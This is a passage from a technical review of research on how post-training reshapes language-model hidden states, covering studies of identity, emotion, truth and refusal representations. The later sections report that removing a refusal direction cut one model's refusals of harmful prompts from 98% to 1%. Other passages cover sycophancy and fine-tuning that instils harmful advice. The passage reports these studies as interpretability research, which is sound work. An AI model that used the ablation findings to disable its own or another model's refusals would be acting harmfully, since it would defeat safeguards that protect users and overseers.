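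The result depended on how the graph chose neighbours. One version picks the states with the smallest angle between them, which depends only on their direction, and another picks those with the smallest Euclidean distance, which also depends on their length. In the base version of Google's Gemma-4-E4B, the identity prompt stood out in the graph based on direction, with a gap of 0.034 and p = 0.002. In the tuned version that signal disappeared (p = 0.439), while the Euclidean graph still separated the prompts (p = 0.042). The first generated state was also shortest, on average, after the identity prompt, which reversed the usual ordering by prompt length. Castillo and colleagues conclude that tuning moved the identity signal from the direction of the states to their length.

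If that is right, it could affect more than the geometry. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) changed either the direction or the length of hidden states, moving them the same distance in both cases. The results suggest that direction mainly affects which tokens attend to which, while length mainly affects how intensely the model processes a state. Gemma 4 is also not the only model to show a change in length after tuning. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) observed larger activations in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B than in its base version. However, a general lengthening would not distinguish one prompt from another, so it would not explain the identity result.

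The evidence for the move is weak. Four models and five geometric measures allow at least 20 comparisons, not counting the control conditions, and 20 tests with no real effect would produce one result below 0.05 on average. The finding about the base model holds up best, because its p = 0.002 would remain significant after a simple correction for 20 tests, which requires 0.0025, whereas correcting for just two tests would make the tuned model's p = 0.042 non-significant. The value of 0.439 doesn't establish that the directional signal is gone, since a weaker signal could also fail to reach significance. Nor does finding a low p-value in one model and a high one in another test the difference between them.

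Gemma is also the only matched pair of base and tuned models. Castillo and colleagues label its post-training "multimodal RLHF". They did not find the reorganisation in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B or Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and conclude that it is specific to multimodal instruction tuning. But they did not measure the base versions of those two models, so they had no baseline for detecting a reorganisation. They also use Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as their example of supervised tuning, although it had preference tuning as well. The paper is a self-described working draft (version 0.3), and its result needs repeating on other pairs before anyone builds on it.

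In a control from the same study, Castillo and colleagues used teacher forcing to hold the reply fixed across system prompts. They attribute about 30% of the difference they saw in free writing, measured with cosines, to the prompt itself. The remaining 70% or so would then depend on the models having written different words, alone or in combination with the prompt. The control concerns the effect of changing a prompt, not the effect of tuning, but it gives some idea of how much the text can contribute.

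The atlas and the identity study together suggest that the answer depends on the property one measures. Changing the weights seems to change how tree-like the hidden states are by about the same amount in a prompt as in the code that follows it. A model's identity shows up largely through what it writes, so comparing free replies would mostly pick up differences in wording. Neither study supports the idea that tuning affects hidden states only once the model starts to write.

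### Reading about emotions and writing about them

In one model family, tuning changed the representation of emotions more in generated text than in prompts. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) measured how well the middle layer separates 20 emotions, such as "calm", "guilty" and "hostile". For prompts, Jeong used three ready-made passages per emotion and took the last state of each. For generated text, the model wrote ten stories per emotion, and Jeong took the state halfway through each. In both cases, the vector for an emotion is the average of its states minus the average for neutral text. The table gives the average cosine between these vectors, so lower values mean better separation.

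| Model | Reading: base | Reading: instruct | Writing: base | Writing: instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.668 | 0.596 | 0.633 | 0.441 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.630 | 0.606 | 0.531 | 0.493 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.597 | 0.601 | 0.439 | 0.442 |

Jeong infers that RLHF strengthens emotion representations when a model writes but changes them little when it reads, and that the size of the effect depends on the model family. The instruct versions of Llama also had supervised tuning, so the effect may not come from RLHF. Mistral has published little about how it tuned its model, so the lack of change in its model might reflect different training. For Llama 3.2, the reading values also changed, by more than a third as much as the writing values.

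Base and instruct models write different stories. An instruct model that follows the request will write a story about guilt, while a base model may drift off topic after two sentences. The instruct model's hidden states could therefore be better separated only because its stories are. Running the base model over the instruct model's stories would test this.

The cosines also need to be compared with a baseline of about 0.5. Every emotion vector starts from the same neutral average, so even unrelated averages with the same spread would have about that cosine, for the same reason that unrelated states have a turning angle of 120°. The table has values above and below this baseline. A fall in cosine could mean that the emotions moved apart or that the neutral average moved closer to them.

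A follow-up paper, *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026), shows that the measurements taken during writing are fragile. It records which emotions each model represents as similar and correlates these patterns between models. When the models read fixed passages, the correlation between base and instruct versions was at least 0.92 in all five families with usable data, and 0.985 in Mistral 7B. Gemma 3 1B was the exception because nearly all of the base model's states pointed in the same direction, which made its comparisons unreliable.

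Jeong then had two instruct models write emotional stories at 16-bit and 8-bit numerical precision, with everything else held fixed. The patterns from the two runs correlated at only 0.527 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.215 in Mistral 7B. Changing the precision therefore altered Mistral's emotion geometry in writing more than all of its post-training altered the geometry in reading. This is probably because the models always chose the most probable token, so a small rounding difference can change one token and, with it, the rest of the story. The earlier study had run its 7B and 8B models in 8-bit and its smaller models in 16-bit, so its differences between families are partly due to precision.

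### Which tokens carry the change?

The prompt and the generated text are both too coarse as units of comparison if tuning acts mainly at a few positions. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) gave base and post-trained models identical prompts, each containing a German text followed by a question about whether a human or an AI had written it. Simple classifiers could distinguish human from AI authorship from the hidden states of each model. But the models' own answers were poor, and on average tuning made them worse.

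To locate the change from tuning, Laubrock ran the base and SFT versions of OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B on the same prompts and copied hidden states from one version into the other. From the middle layers onwards, copying the states of the tokens after the text in the prompt (the question and the answer cue) carried over the change in the answers, while copying the states of the text itself did not. In lower layers, the states of the text contributed to the change in one of the two models. The comparison covers only supervised tuning.

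The pattern was similar on a task where tuning helped, judging whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" are true. By the middle layers, the improvement again came from the hidden states of the tokens after the statement. In lower layers, those of the statement's tokens contributed in all four models Laubrock traced, strongly in one.

An average over a whole prompt could easily miss a change of this kind. If a prompt has a 200-token text and a 20-token question, and tuning lowers the turning angle by 10° on the question only, the average would fall by less than 1°. However, Laubrock's swaps show which states affect the answer but don't measure how far tuning moved them, so the change in geometry could be spread differently across the prompt.

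The tokens at the boundary between prompt and reply seem especially influential. When a model writes, it stores the keys and values that attention needs from earlier tokens instead of recomputing them. Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, fine-tuned three models on 12 narrow behaviors, then had the original model write its reply using the keys and values that the fine-tuned model had stored for the prompt. Conventions such as answering in German or refusing harmless requests mostly carried over. Dispositions such as giving harmful advice carried over substantially, but often only if the last prompt token also came from the fine-tuned model. Skills such as extracting data into a fixed format generally did not carry over, so fine-tuning must affect these skills while the model writes.

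The largest effects came from a few tokens in the system prompt and the chat template. These tokens were the same in every training example, and Loos and Eberle suggest that fine-tuning can write a behavior into positions the model sees every time. Expecting the same of preference tuning is an extrapolation, although it also teaches conventions and dispositions through a fixed template. The starting models had already been instruction-tuned, and the fine-tuning adjusted only a small set of added weights. With higher learning rates or full fine-tuning, the models relied less on the stored prompt. Minder and colleagues provide some support for the extrapolation from an actual base and chat pair, Gemma 2 2B, where template tokens played a role in several of the chat-specific features.

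Within the reply, tuning seems to matter most at the start. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) compared a DPO model with its reference model at each token of a reply, giving both models the same preceding text. This isolates preference tuning better than comparing any base model with its instruct version. The two models' next-token probabilities differed most over the first tokens of the reply, and the difference then shrank considerably. If hidden states follow the same pattern, the later parts of two freely generated replies would differ mainly because the models began them differently. But hidden states may not follow it, since similar probabilities can come from quite different states.

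*Sparse but Critical* (2026) reports a similar profile for RLVR on competition mathematics. The average difference from the base model's probabilities is highest near the beginning of the reply, lower in the middle and slightly higher again at the end, where the model formats its answer and stops. But in individual replies, large differences occur sporadically throughout, so looking only at the first few tokens of each reply would miss some of what tuning does.

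## Which training stage changes the geometry?

Comparing a base model with its instruct version shows only the combined effect of several training stages. Let $G$ be any measure of the hidden states on a fixed set of texts, such as effective rank or the average turning angle. For a model that went through SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order, the total change has three parts:

$$G_{\text{final}} - G_{\text{base}} = \underbrace{(G_{\text{SFT}} - G_{\text{base}})}_{\text{SFT}} + \underbrace{(G_{\text{DPO}} - G_{\text{SFT}})}_{\text{preference tuning}} + \underbrace{(G_{\text{final}} - G_{\text{DPO}})}_{\text{RLVR}} .$$

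Measuring the effect of preference tuning requires the checkpoints saved just before and just after it. If only the base and final models are compared, opposite changes from different stages can cancel unnoticed. For example, if SFT raised the effective rank by 10, DPO raised it by another 5 and RLVR lowered it by 15, the base and final models would have the same rank, and post-training would seem to have had no effect on it.

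Many developers release only the base and final models, so nobody can tell how much of the gap between Qwen2.5-7B and its Instruct version in the hyperbolicity atlas comes from supervised tuning and how much from preference tuning. The Allen Institute for AI publishes a checkpoint after each training stage of its Tülu models, which makes them much more useful for this question.

A training stage combines an objective with a dataset, a learning rate and a number of steps. If the geometry changes during DPO, the cause could be the DPO loss or the new texts. To isolate the effect of the objective, a researcher would train two copies of one checkpoint, one with SFT on the preferred responses and one with DPO on the same responses paired with the rejected ones.

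### Effective rank in Tülu 3.1

Li and colleagues followed Tülu 3.1 8B, which the Allen Institute made from Llama 3.1 8B with SFT, DPO and RLVR. The effective rank rose steadily during SFT, kept rising during DPO, the preference-tuning stage, and fell steadily during RLVR. One instruct model could therefore have a higher effective rank than its base model, and another a lower one, just because the first recipe ended with DPO and the second with a long RLVR stage.

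A rise in effective rank is not in itself good or bad. During pretraining, the effective rank of the OLMo 2 and Pythia models dropped quickly, then grew two- or threefold, then fell again, while the loss went down almost throughout. Li and colleagues call the growth "entropy-seeking" and the later fall "compression-seeking", and use the same names for the post-training stages.

A rise in effective rank also doesn't have to mean that the model has begun to use new directions. Suppose one direction holds half of the variance and 100 others share the rest equally. The effective rank is then 20. If the variance along the dominant direction halves and nothing else changes, the rank doubles to about 41. A single direction can therefore change the measure a lot, and that direction may matter little to what the model can do. When Li and colleagues removed the ten directions of greatest variance from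 OLMo 2 7B, a base model, its accuracy on a set of science questions fell only from 0.970 to 0.966. When they kept only those ten, accuracy fell to 0.155. They take this as a reason to use measures of the full spectrum. It is also a reason to be careful with effective rank, which depends strongly on the largest variance shares.

Their explanation for the rise during DPO is that the DPO loss is a contrastive loss. Write $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ for the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses, which are $\beta$ times the logarithms of the ratios $\rho_w$ and $\rho_l$ in the DPO loss. For one preference pair,

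$$-\log \sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l) = -\log \frac{e^{\hat r_w}}{e^{\hat r_w} + e^{\hat r_l}} .$$

The right-hand side is the loss for picking the preferred response out of two. Contrastive methods in computer vision use the same form of loss, with one matching image and many non-matching ones, and their representations become more complex as the network learns to tell the images apart. DPO would be the case with a single negative example.

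DPO's loss does have the form of a contrastive loss, but this explains less about the geometry than it seems to. Vision methods such as SimCLR compute their scores from the similarity of two representations, so the loss directly pushes representations apart. DPO's scores are log-probabilities of whole responses, which the model can change in many ways without spreading out its hidden states. The analogy also applies to other training stages. Ordinary next-token training has the same form, with tens of thousands of other tokens as negatives, yet it lowered the effective rank over long stretches of pretraining. RLVR also raises the probability of some responses relative to others, and the rank fell there too.

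Li and colleagues suggest that the growing rank during SFT reflects the memorising of particular instructions, at some cost to robustness. Their evidence comes from a different model, OLMo 2 1B. They fine-tuned checkpoints from its pretraining separately on two datasets, Anthropic's HH (conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness) and AlpacaFarm. The later the checkpoint, the better the HH version predicted HH data and the worse it predicted AlpacaFarm data. In a comparison of answers, the HH version's win rate against the AlpacaFarm version fell from 14% to 9%. So models with more pretraining, which also had a higher effective rank, depended more on the choice of fine-tuning data. But the experiment varied the amount of pretraining, which changes many things besides rank.

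The RLVR result comes with a behavioural test on AMC-23, a set of competition mathematics problems. The score pass@$k$ is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers to a problem is right. With $N$ samples, of which $c$ are correct, the estimate for one problem is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{N-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k},$$

and Li and colleagues used $N = 512$. A large $k$ gives credit for rare successes. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, it has a 15% chance of solving it within 16 attempts and a 92% chance within 256.

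After 2,400 steps of RLVR, the model did better than the DPO checkpoint it started from at pass@16 but worse at pass@256. Some intermediate RLVR checkpoints also beat the final one at pass@256. RLVR thus seems to have made the model more reliable at finding answers it already found fairly often, while it stopped finding some rarer ones, which fits a loss of output diversity. Li and colleagues link this to the falling rank but describe their findings as "primarily correlational". Both trends come from a single training run, and any two steady trends in the same run would be correlated.

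The Tülu result describes a cloud of last-layer states, one from each text, not a path. If tuning added a fixed vector to every state in a text, with a different vector for each text, the cloud could gain many dimensions while the shape of every path stayed the same. The study shows that the stages can affect hidden states in opposite ways, but we can't use it to predict the shape of the token path.

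### Does DPO sharpen the last layers?

*SPINAL* (Das, Saha and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict Li and colleagues' finding that DPO spread the last layer's hidden states over more directions. It reports that DPO concentrates the states of the last ten or so layers in fewer directions, which it calls sharpening.

SPINAL combines two quantities for each layer. One is a spectral exponent $\alpha$, which summarises how quickly the singular values $\sigma_k$ fall when ranked from largest to smallest. (A singular value is proportional to the square root of the variance along one direction.) The other describes the depth path of a single token. The researchers apply the model's output matrix to the hidden state at each layer, as if that layer were the last, and get a provisional set of next-token probabilities. The distance between the probabilities $p$ at one layer and $q$ at the next is

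$$\mathcal{L} = 2 \arccos \sum_y \sqrt{p(y)\,q(y)} ,$$

which is 0 for identical probabilities and $\pi$ for probabilities that have no token in common. If one layer splits its probability evenly between two tokens and the next gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the distance is 0.93. Across models that Das and colleagues call aligned, $\alpha$ rises in the last layers and $\mathcal{L}$ falls, so the provisional prediction settles earlier.

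Whether the rise in $\alpha$ means sharpening depends on which of two definitions one uses, and the paper contains both. The abstract defines $\alpha$ as minus the slope of $\log \sigma_k$ against $\log k$. The method section, the step-by-step recipe and the appendices define it as minus *one divided by* that slope:

| | Abstract | Method section |
|---|---|---|
| Model of the singular values | $\sigma_k \propto k^{-\alpha}$ | $\sigma_k \propto k^{-1/\alpha}$ |
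| $\sigma_{100}$ as a share of $\sigma_{10}$ if $\alpha = 1$ | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| $\sigma_{100}$ as a share of $\sigma_{10}$ if $\alpha = 2$ | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| A rise in $\alpha$ means | A steeper spectrum | A flatter spectrum |

A rising $\alpha$ means that the variance has spread out, according to the formula the researchers give for their estimates. One appendix also says that $\alpha$ increases "when the tail decays more slowly", but the main text and another appendix describe the same rise as concentration. If the code follows the method section, DPO flattened the spectrum in the last layers, the same direction of change as in Tülu 3.1, and the conflict disappears. The conflict is real if the code instead follows the abstract, and the version of 8 January 2026 does not make clear which one it follows.

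Agreement in direction would still be weak support. Das and colleagues fit the slope after leaving out the largest tenth of the singular values, which influence effective rank most. They describe the input to the fit both as an average over all prompt tokens and as the last prompt token alone. In one appendix, they also treat singular values and their squares as interchangeable for estimating the exponent, although squaring doubles the slope and so halves $\alpha$.

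The headline scores have a problem too. Das and colleagues combine three components,

$$\text{score} = 0.4\,\Delta + 0.2\,S + 0.3\,F ,$$

where $\Delta$ adds up the rise in $\alpha$ and the fall in $\mathcal{L}$ (divided by $\pi$) over the last ten layers, relative to the base model. $S$ measures how smoothly the two quantities change from layer to layer, and equals $1/(1+C)$ for a printed roughness $C$. $F$ is the share of the DPO gradient that falls on those layers. Putting the printed components into this formula does not give the printed scores:

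| Model | $\Delta$ | $C$ | $F$ | Printed score | Score from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 0.184 | 0.137 | 0.642 | 0.779 | 0.442 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.152 | 0.128 | 0.613 | 0.731 | 0.422 |
| Llama 3 | 0.134 | 0.122 | 0.591 | 0.705 | 0.409 |
| DeepSeek | 0.126 | 0.146 | 0.576 | 0.681 | 0.398 |
| Qwen | 0.119 | 0.153 | 0.562 | 0.665 | 0.390 |

Rounding cannot explain the gap, because Phi-2 could score only 0.57 even if $S$ and $F$ both had their maximum value of 1. The order of the five models stays the same after the recalculation. An appendix gives another formula, with equal weights and components standardised across the models being compared, so the printed scores may come from a different version of the method.

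Das and colleagues also give scores of 0.40 to 0.46 for the base models. These cannot come from the formula, because $\Delta$ is zero when a base model is compared with itself, and a base model has no DPO gradient from which to compute $F$. Yet they are five of the ten data points behind the reported correlations between the score and behaviour (−0.85 for compliance with harmful requests, +0.89 for the quality of refusals).

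The changes are small. $\Delta$ is a sum over ten layers, so Phi-2's 0.184 is an average of 0.018 per layer for the two quantities combined. For comparison, $\alpha$ lies between about 1.35 and 1.75 in the paper's plot of a representative pair.

Finally, the comparisons do not clearly isolate DPO. The main text calls all five models DPO-aligned, but an appendix says that "aligned" can mean SFT, preference tuning or both. A supporting comparison uses the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.2 3B, which differ by both SFT and preference tuning. One control on Phi-2 does provide evidence about the training objective, since training with reward modelling and no DPO gave a $\Delta$ of 0.063, about a third of the DPO model's value. In another control, the pattern vanished when the researchers randomised the last layers, but this would remove almost any pattern in those layers, whatever its cause.

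### Where in the network does preference tuning act?

The late layers' share of the gradient is the most direct evidence that DPO works mainly on them. SPINAL reports that the last ten layers received 56% to 64% of the gradient. In Phi-2, which has 32 layers, an even spread would give them 31%. But a large gradient on a layer's weights does not guarantee a large change in its hidden states, and a small change in an early layer can grow as later layers process it.

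*Alignment is Localized* (2025) instead locates the effect near the middle layer, based on one pair of 16-layer models and a small set of preference data. The study measured how far tuning had moved the hidden states at each layer, then used LASSO regression to find which of these distances predicted the gain in probability for preferred responses. Only layer 8 had a nonzero coefficient. LASSO sets weak coefficients to exactly zero and tends to keep only one of several closely related predictors. Distances at neighbouring layers are probably closely related, so the regression alone would exaggerate how local the effect is. However, the study also copied hidden states between the models, and the effect of doing so peaked around the same layer.

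*Layer-wise Gradient Disentanglement*, a gradient analysis of DPO, suggests that the layers DPO changes depend on the training example. Examples with complicated content mainly drove updates to the lower layers, while uncertainty about which of two similar responses was better affected the upper layers. A preference dataset with many difficult prompts might therefore change different layers from one with many closely matched responses.

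The difference between SFT and DPO weight changes may not be concentrated at any particular depth. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (2026) compared seven LoRA adapters, small sets of added weights that hold everything a model learned in fine-tuning. Three were trained with ordinary SFT and four with DPO on reversed preferences, which rewarded harmful responses. The signal that distinguished the two groups was not concentrated in early, middle or late layers. After 600 steps of DPO, when the models' behaviour differed most, overall summaries such as the adapter's effective rank were within 4% of the SFT average. A classifier that used separate values for each layer could still sort all seven adapters correctly. The sample is very small, and the two groups differed in their data as well as their objective, but the result suggests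 that a single number for a whole model can miss a change that appears in the layer-by-layer values.

One study points to a middle layer, another to the last ten layers, and a third finds no preferred depth, so there is little reason to measure path shape only near the output.

### SFT moves a behaviour's subspace further than DPO does

*Rewriting or Reweighting?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the controlled experiment that would separate the effects of different training objectives. It examines whether training changes the part of the representation that supports a behaviour (rewriting) or leaves that part in place and changes how the model uses it (reweighting). It covers two unwanted behaviours: repetition, where a model gets stuck in a loop, and sycophancy, where it agrees with whatever the user believes.

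To find the units related to a behaviour, the researchers train a classifier to detect it from the activity of units in the feedforward networks, with a penalty that makes the classifier rely on few units. Across 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and Llama families, it picked 20 to 61 units for repetition and 42 to 101 for sycophancy. Principal component analysis then reduces these units to a few directions, which span a subspace that the paper calls a chart. Scaling the selected units up or down changed how often the models repeated themselves.

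To compare two checkpoints, let the columns of $U_a$ and $U_b$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, each with $r$ dimensions. The overlap is

$$S(a,b) = \frac{1}{r}\,\lVert U_a^\top U_b \rVert_F^2 ,$$

the sum of all squared dot products between the two sets of vectors, divided by $r$. Identical subspaces have an overlap of 1 and perpendicular ones an overlap of 0. Two planes that share one direction and are perpendicular in the other have an overlap of 0.5. For two lines, the overlap is the squared cosine of the angle between them, so lines 30° apart have an overlap of 0.75.

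Because released base and instruct pairs differ in more than the training objective, Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B themselves with SFT, with DPO directly on the base model, and with SFT followed by DPO. They ran each method twice per behaviour, once to increase it and once to decrease it.

| Overlap with the base model's subspace | SFT | DPO from base | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
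| Repetition, trained up | 0.693 | 0.960 | 0.598 |
| Repetition, trained down | 0.711 | 0.920 | 0.604 |
| Sycophancy, trained up | 0.773 | 0.938 | 0.721 |
| Sycophancy, trained down | 0.804 | 0.939 | 0.605 |
| Average | 0.745 | 0.939 | 0.632 |
| Average angle | 25.1° | 7.6° | 32.8° |

SFT moved the subspace considerably further than DPO in all four settings. Intermediate checkpoints show that SFT moved it quickly. Under DPO, the overlap stayed high throughout, so DPO did not move the subspace and then bring it back. Wang and colleagues conclude that SFT tends to rewrite the geometry of a behaviour, while reward optimisation mainly reweights it.

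The behaviour scores in the same table suggest a more mundane explanation, that the DPO runs did not change behaviour much. Each run has two scores. With SFT, the models trained towards and away from sycophancy ended far apart, at 0.89 and 0.44 on the first score and 0.65 and 0.33 on the second. With DPO from the base model, they ended much closer, at 0.37 and 0.34 on the first and 0.47 and 0.44 on the second. On one of the repetition scores, the DPO model trained to repeat *less* was slightly above the one trained to repeat more (0.43 against 0.40). SFT followed by DPO separated the two training directions most clearly overall, and it also moved the subspace furthest. The distance the subspace moved may therefore depend on how much the behaviour changed, regardless of the loss used. A fair test would compare SFT and DPO checkpoints with the same amount of behaviour change.

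"Rewriting" may also be too strong a word for what SFT did. Wang and colleagues measure how well the base model's subspace separates cases with and without the behaviour in the trained model, as a fraction of how well the trained model's own subspace does. They take a value near 1 to mean that the base model's subspace still works, and a value far below 1 to mean that the behaviour has moved to a new one. After SFT, the values were between 0.81 and 0.97, so the base model's subspace was still nearly as useful as the trained model's, although the two were about 25° apart on average.

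An overlap also needs to be compared with a chance baseline. Two random $r$-dimensional subspaces of a $D$-dimensional space have an average overlap of $r/D$. In the Llama comparisons, $D$ is the number of units used, which was 26 for repetition and 92 for sycophancy. If the subspaces had nine dimensions, roughly the number needed to capture 90% of the variance in the base model, the overlap expected by chance would be 0.35 for repetition and 0.10 for sycophancy. An overlap of 0.6 would then be much weaker evidence of preservation for repetition than for sycophancy. Both unit counts also match the number of units selected in the base model. If the researchers kept those units for every checkpoint, the overlap could not be used to detect whether a behaviour had moved to other units.

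The last column is the most informative about preference tuning, because developers normally apply DPO to an SFT model. In all four settings, DPO after SFT shifted the subspace and left the model further from the base than SFT alone did. The paper's summary that DPO preserves the inherited geometry refers to DPO applied directly to a base model, and few released models have been trained that way. The term "reward optimisation" is also broader than the evidence, since DPO was the only form of it in these runs. Neither this study nor the work on Tülu 3.1 tested RLHF with a separate reward model, so almost all the stage-by-stage evidence on the geometry of preference tuning is about DPO.

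Released pairs of base and instruct models still support the idea that post-training leaves much of this structure in place. For sycophancy, Wang and colleagues aligned the subspaces of different models by finding the combinations of directions that correlated best on the same examples. The average correlation was 0.75 between a base model and its own instruct version, 0.63 between models of the same family and 0.48 across families, compared with 0.22 for random units. By this measure, a model that had gone through all the stages of post-training was still more similar to its base model than models of the same family were to each other.

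### What happens in the first steps of fine-tuning?

Checkpoints saved only at the end of each training stage don't show when during the stage the geometry changed. In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) saved checkpoints as often as every five steps. They used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with LoRA adapters to train models to imitate the preferred responses in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of paired responses with human preferences. They call this alignment fine-tuning, but the loss did not use the rejected responses, so the study is about SFT on preference data.

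Persistent homology describes the shape of a cloud of points at every scale. It places a ball around each point and grows all the balls at the same rate. As balls meet, their points join into groups, and eventually into a single group. Rings of points can also form loops, which fill in as the balls grow. The method records the ball sizes at which each group or loop appears and disappears, and draws that range as a bar. In this study, each point is the last token's state for one prompt, so this too is a cloud across texts, not a path.

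The researchers measured how much the loop bars changed from one checkpoint to the next. In all four models, the change rose quickly, peaked and then declined. In Gemma 3 1B, for instance, it peaked near step 20. To test whether chance could explain this early concentration, they shuffled the order of the checkpoints and measured how often the first third of training still contained as much of the total change. The real order had significantly more early change in 11 of 12 combinations of model and training data. Repeating the runs with other random seeds gave nearly the same curves.

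Much simpler measures, namely the cloud's average position, its variance and the average distance between points, also changed fastest at the start, although they settled sooner than the loops did. The models' output probabilities followed the same pattern. In nine dense runs, the loops peaked at the same checkpoint as the output or one checkpoint sooner, which is the smallest difference the experiment could detect. The early burst probably reflects how fine-tuning proceeds in general, with large corrections first. Studies of a training stage that use evenly spaced checkpoints may therefore miss most of the movement.

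During the burst, there was no detectable difference between the versions trained on helpfulness data, harmlessness data and both. By the end of training, the three versions had moved in broadly the same direction but by different amounts, and the harmlessness version had usually moved furthest. The evidence for this later difference is weaker because the full-length comparison had only one run per dataset, too few for a meaningful significance test.

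The direction of the overall change depended on the starting model. Malhotra and colleagues computed the entropy of the bar lengths for the groups, which is high when the bars have similar lengths and low when a few long bars stand out. It fell in the three base models (TinyLlama 1.1B, Gemma 3 1B and Mistral 7B) and rose in Phi-3-mini, which Microsoft had already instruction-tuned. They describe this as compression in the base models and enrichment in the tuned one. Refusals of harmful requests stayed at about 2% to 3% in the base models but reached 8% to 40% in Phi-3-mini.

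One tuned model is not enough to establish that prior tuning made the difference, because Phi-3-mini also has its own developer, architecture and pretraining data, any of which could also matter. Running the same fine-tuning on Mistral 7B and on its Instruct version would be a much better test. The fine-tuned models' entropy also could not have risen much higher. Each calculation used 160 points, which produce 159 bars, so the entropy cannot exceed $\ln 159 = 5.07$. Random points from a normal distribution gave about this value, and the researchers note that the fine-tuned models came close to it.

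The fall in entropy in the base models seems to conflict with the work on Tülu 3.1, where SFT raised the effective rank, but both results could hold for the same model. If SFT sorted prompts into several tight groups, each in a different direction, the variance would spread over more directions and the effective rank would rise. Points within each group would join almost at once, while the groups would stay apart for longer. This would produce a few long bars among many short ones, lowering the entropy. The experiments also differed in almost every other respect, including the size of the dataset (a few thousand examples against about a million) and the layer measured. Computing both measures on the Tülu checkpoints would show whether SFT forms such groups, and whether DPO adds to them or breaks them up.

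## Does tuning create new representations or reuse those of the base model?

Tuning seems to reuse most of the base model's representations. The directions that separate true from false statements are nearly the same in a base model and its tuned version, and so is the arrangement of emotion representations in most model families. Refusal is the clearest exception, with new structure that appears mainly during supervised fine-tuning, before preference tuning begins.

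One position in this debate is that tuning builds internal structure that the base model lacks. The other is that pretraining already left the structure in place, and tuning changes when and how strongly the model uses it. To put this more exactly, suppose that the hidden state of token $t$ is roughly a sum of concept directions $d_j$, each with a strength $f_j(t)$:

$$h_t \approx \sum_j f_j(t)\, d_j .$$

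Tuning could create new representations by adding directions $d_j$, or reuse those of the base model by keeping its directions and changing their strengths $f_j(t)$. Either change can alter the shape of the token path, because each step is the sum of the directions, weighted by how much their strengths change from one token to the next. A tuned model can therefore reuse the base model's directions and still have paths of a different shape.

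Researchers usually find a concept's direction by taking the average hidden state over examples with the concept and subtracting the average over examples without it. If tuning reuses the base model's structure, a direction from the base model should still separate the examples in the tuned model, and adding it to the tuned model's states should still change the output. If tuning builds new structure, neither model's direction should work in the other. If the tuned direction works in the base model but the base direction fails in the tuned one, the base model can already use the tuned direction but doesn't activate it in the right circumstances.

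### Truth keeps its direction and refusal does not

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, ran these tests on Llama 3.1 8B and two models made from it. Meta's Instruct version had supervised and preference tuning, while the Tülu 3 SFT checkpoint had only supervised tuning. Neither tuned model derives from the other, so the difference between them can't be attributed to preference tuning alone.

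For truth, each model was given four labelled statements and judged whether a fifth was true, such as a claim that a city is in a given country. The three models' truth directions had high cosine similarity to one another. A probe trained on the base model's states classified the Instruct model's states about as well as the Instruct model's own probe did, differing by less than 4 percentage points on all six test sets. The base model's direction also flipped the Instruct model's answers between true and false about as effectively as the Instruct model's own direction did.

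Facts also stayed in the same places. Du, Li and colleagues copied hidden states from a true statement into a false one, one token and layer at a time, and mapped where this changed the answer. The maps for the base and Instruct models correlated at 0.98 or higher. Some of that agreement is unavoidable, since the information has to enter at the words that name the city and the country. Copying the base model's states into a tuned model nearly always worked, but the reverse often failed. Apparently, the tuned models could still use the old representations but also produced some that the base model could not use.

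The results for refusal were different. The table shows the share of prompts each model refused before and after the researchers removed a refusal direction from its states or added one.

| | Base | Tülu 3 SFT | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts, no change | 21% | 99% | 98% |
| Harmful prompts, own direction removed | 17% | 79% | 1% |
| Harmful prompts, base direction removed | 17% | 99% | 95% |
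| Harmless prompts, no change | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmless prompts, own direction added | 59% | 100% | 100% |
| Harmless prompts, base direction added | 59% | 85% | 8% |

The base model's refusal direction hardly affected the Instruct model, and its cosine similarity with both tuned models' refusal directions was very low. Du, Li and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction. This conclusion fits the Instruct model better than the SFT model, which refused 85% of harmless prompts when they added the base model's direction. The SFT model evidently still responded to that direction, though it didn't need it to refuse.

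The base direction may also be a poor measure of refusal. The base model refused only a fifth of the harmful prompts, so the difference between its states on harmful and harmless prompts probably reflects their subject matter more than refusal. The researchers also searched every layer and token position for the most effective direction in each model. If the directions chosen for different models came from different layers or positions, that alone could lower the cosine.

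Transfer from the instruct model to the base model works better. Kissane and colleagues (2024), cited by Du, Li and colleagues, found that base models refuse some harmful requests and that a refusal direction from an instruct model also works in its base model. This is the mixed outcome, because the base model can already turn the signal into a refusal, but tuning may have added the link from a harmful request to that signal. In an earlier comparison that Du, Li and colleagues also cite, Panickssery and colleagues found that the base and chat versions of Llama 2 had similar steering vectors for answering multiple-choice questions.

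*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) examines the training stages separately, using released OLMo checkpoints and 60 harmful prompts. The base model seldom refused, and removing its estimated refusal direction had a negligible effect. The SFT checkpoint refused nearly all the prompts and had a working refusal direction, which stayed closely aligned with the final one through DPO and RLVR. But removing the direction reduced refusals much less at the SFT checkpoint than at the later ones. The Tülu SFT model in the table also still refused 79% of harmful prompts after its own direction was removed. Preference tuning may therefore make refusals depend more on a direction that SFT already created.

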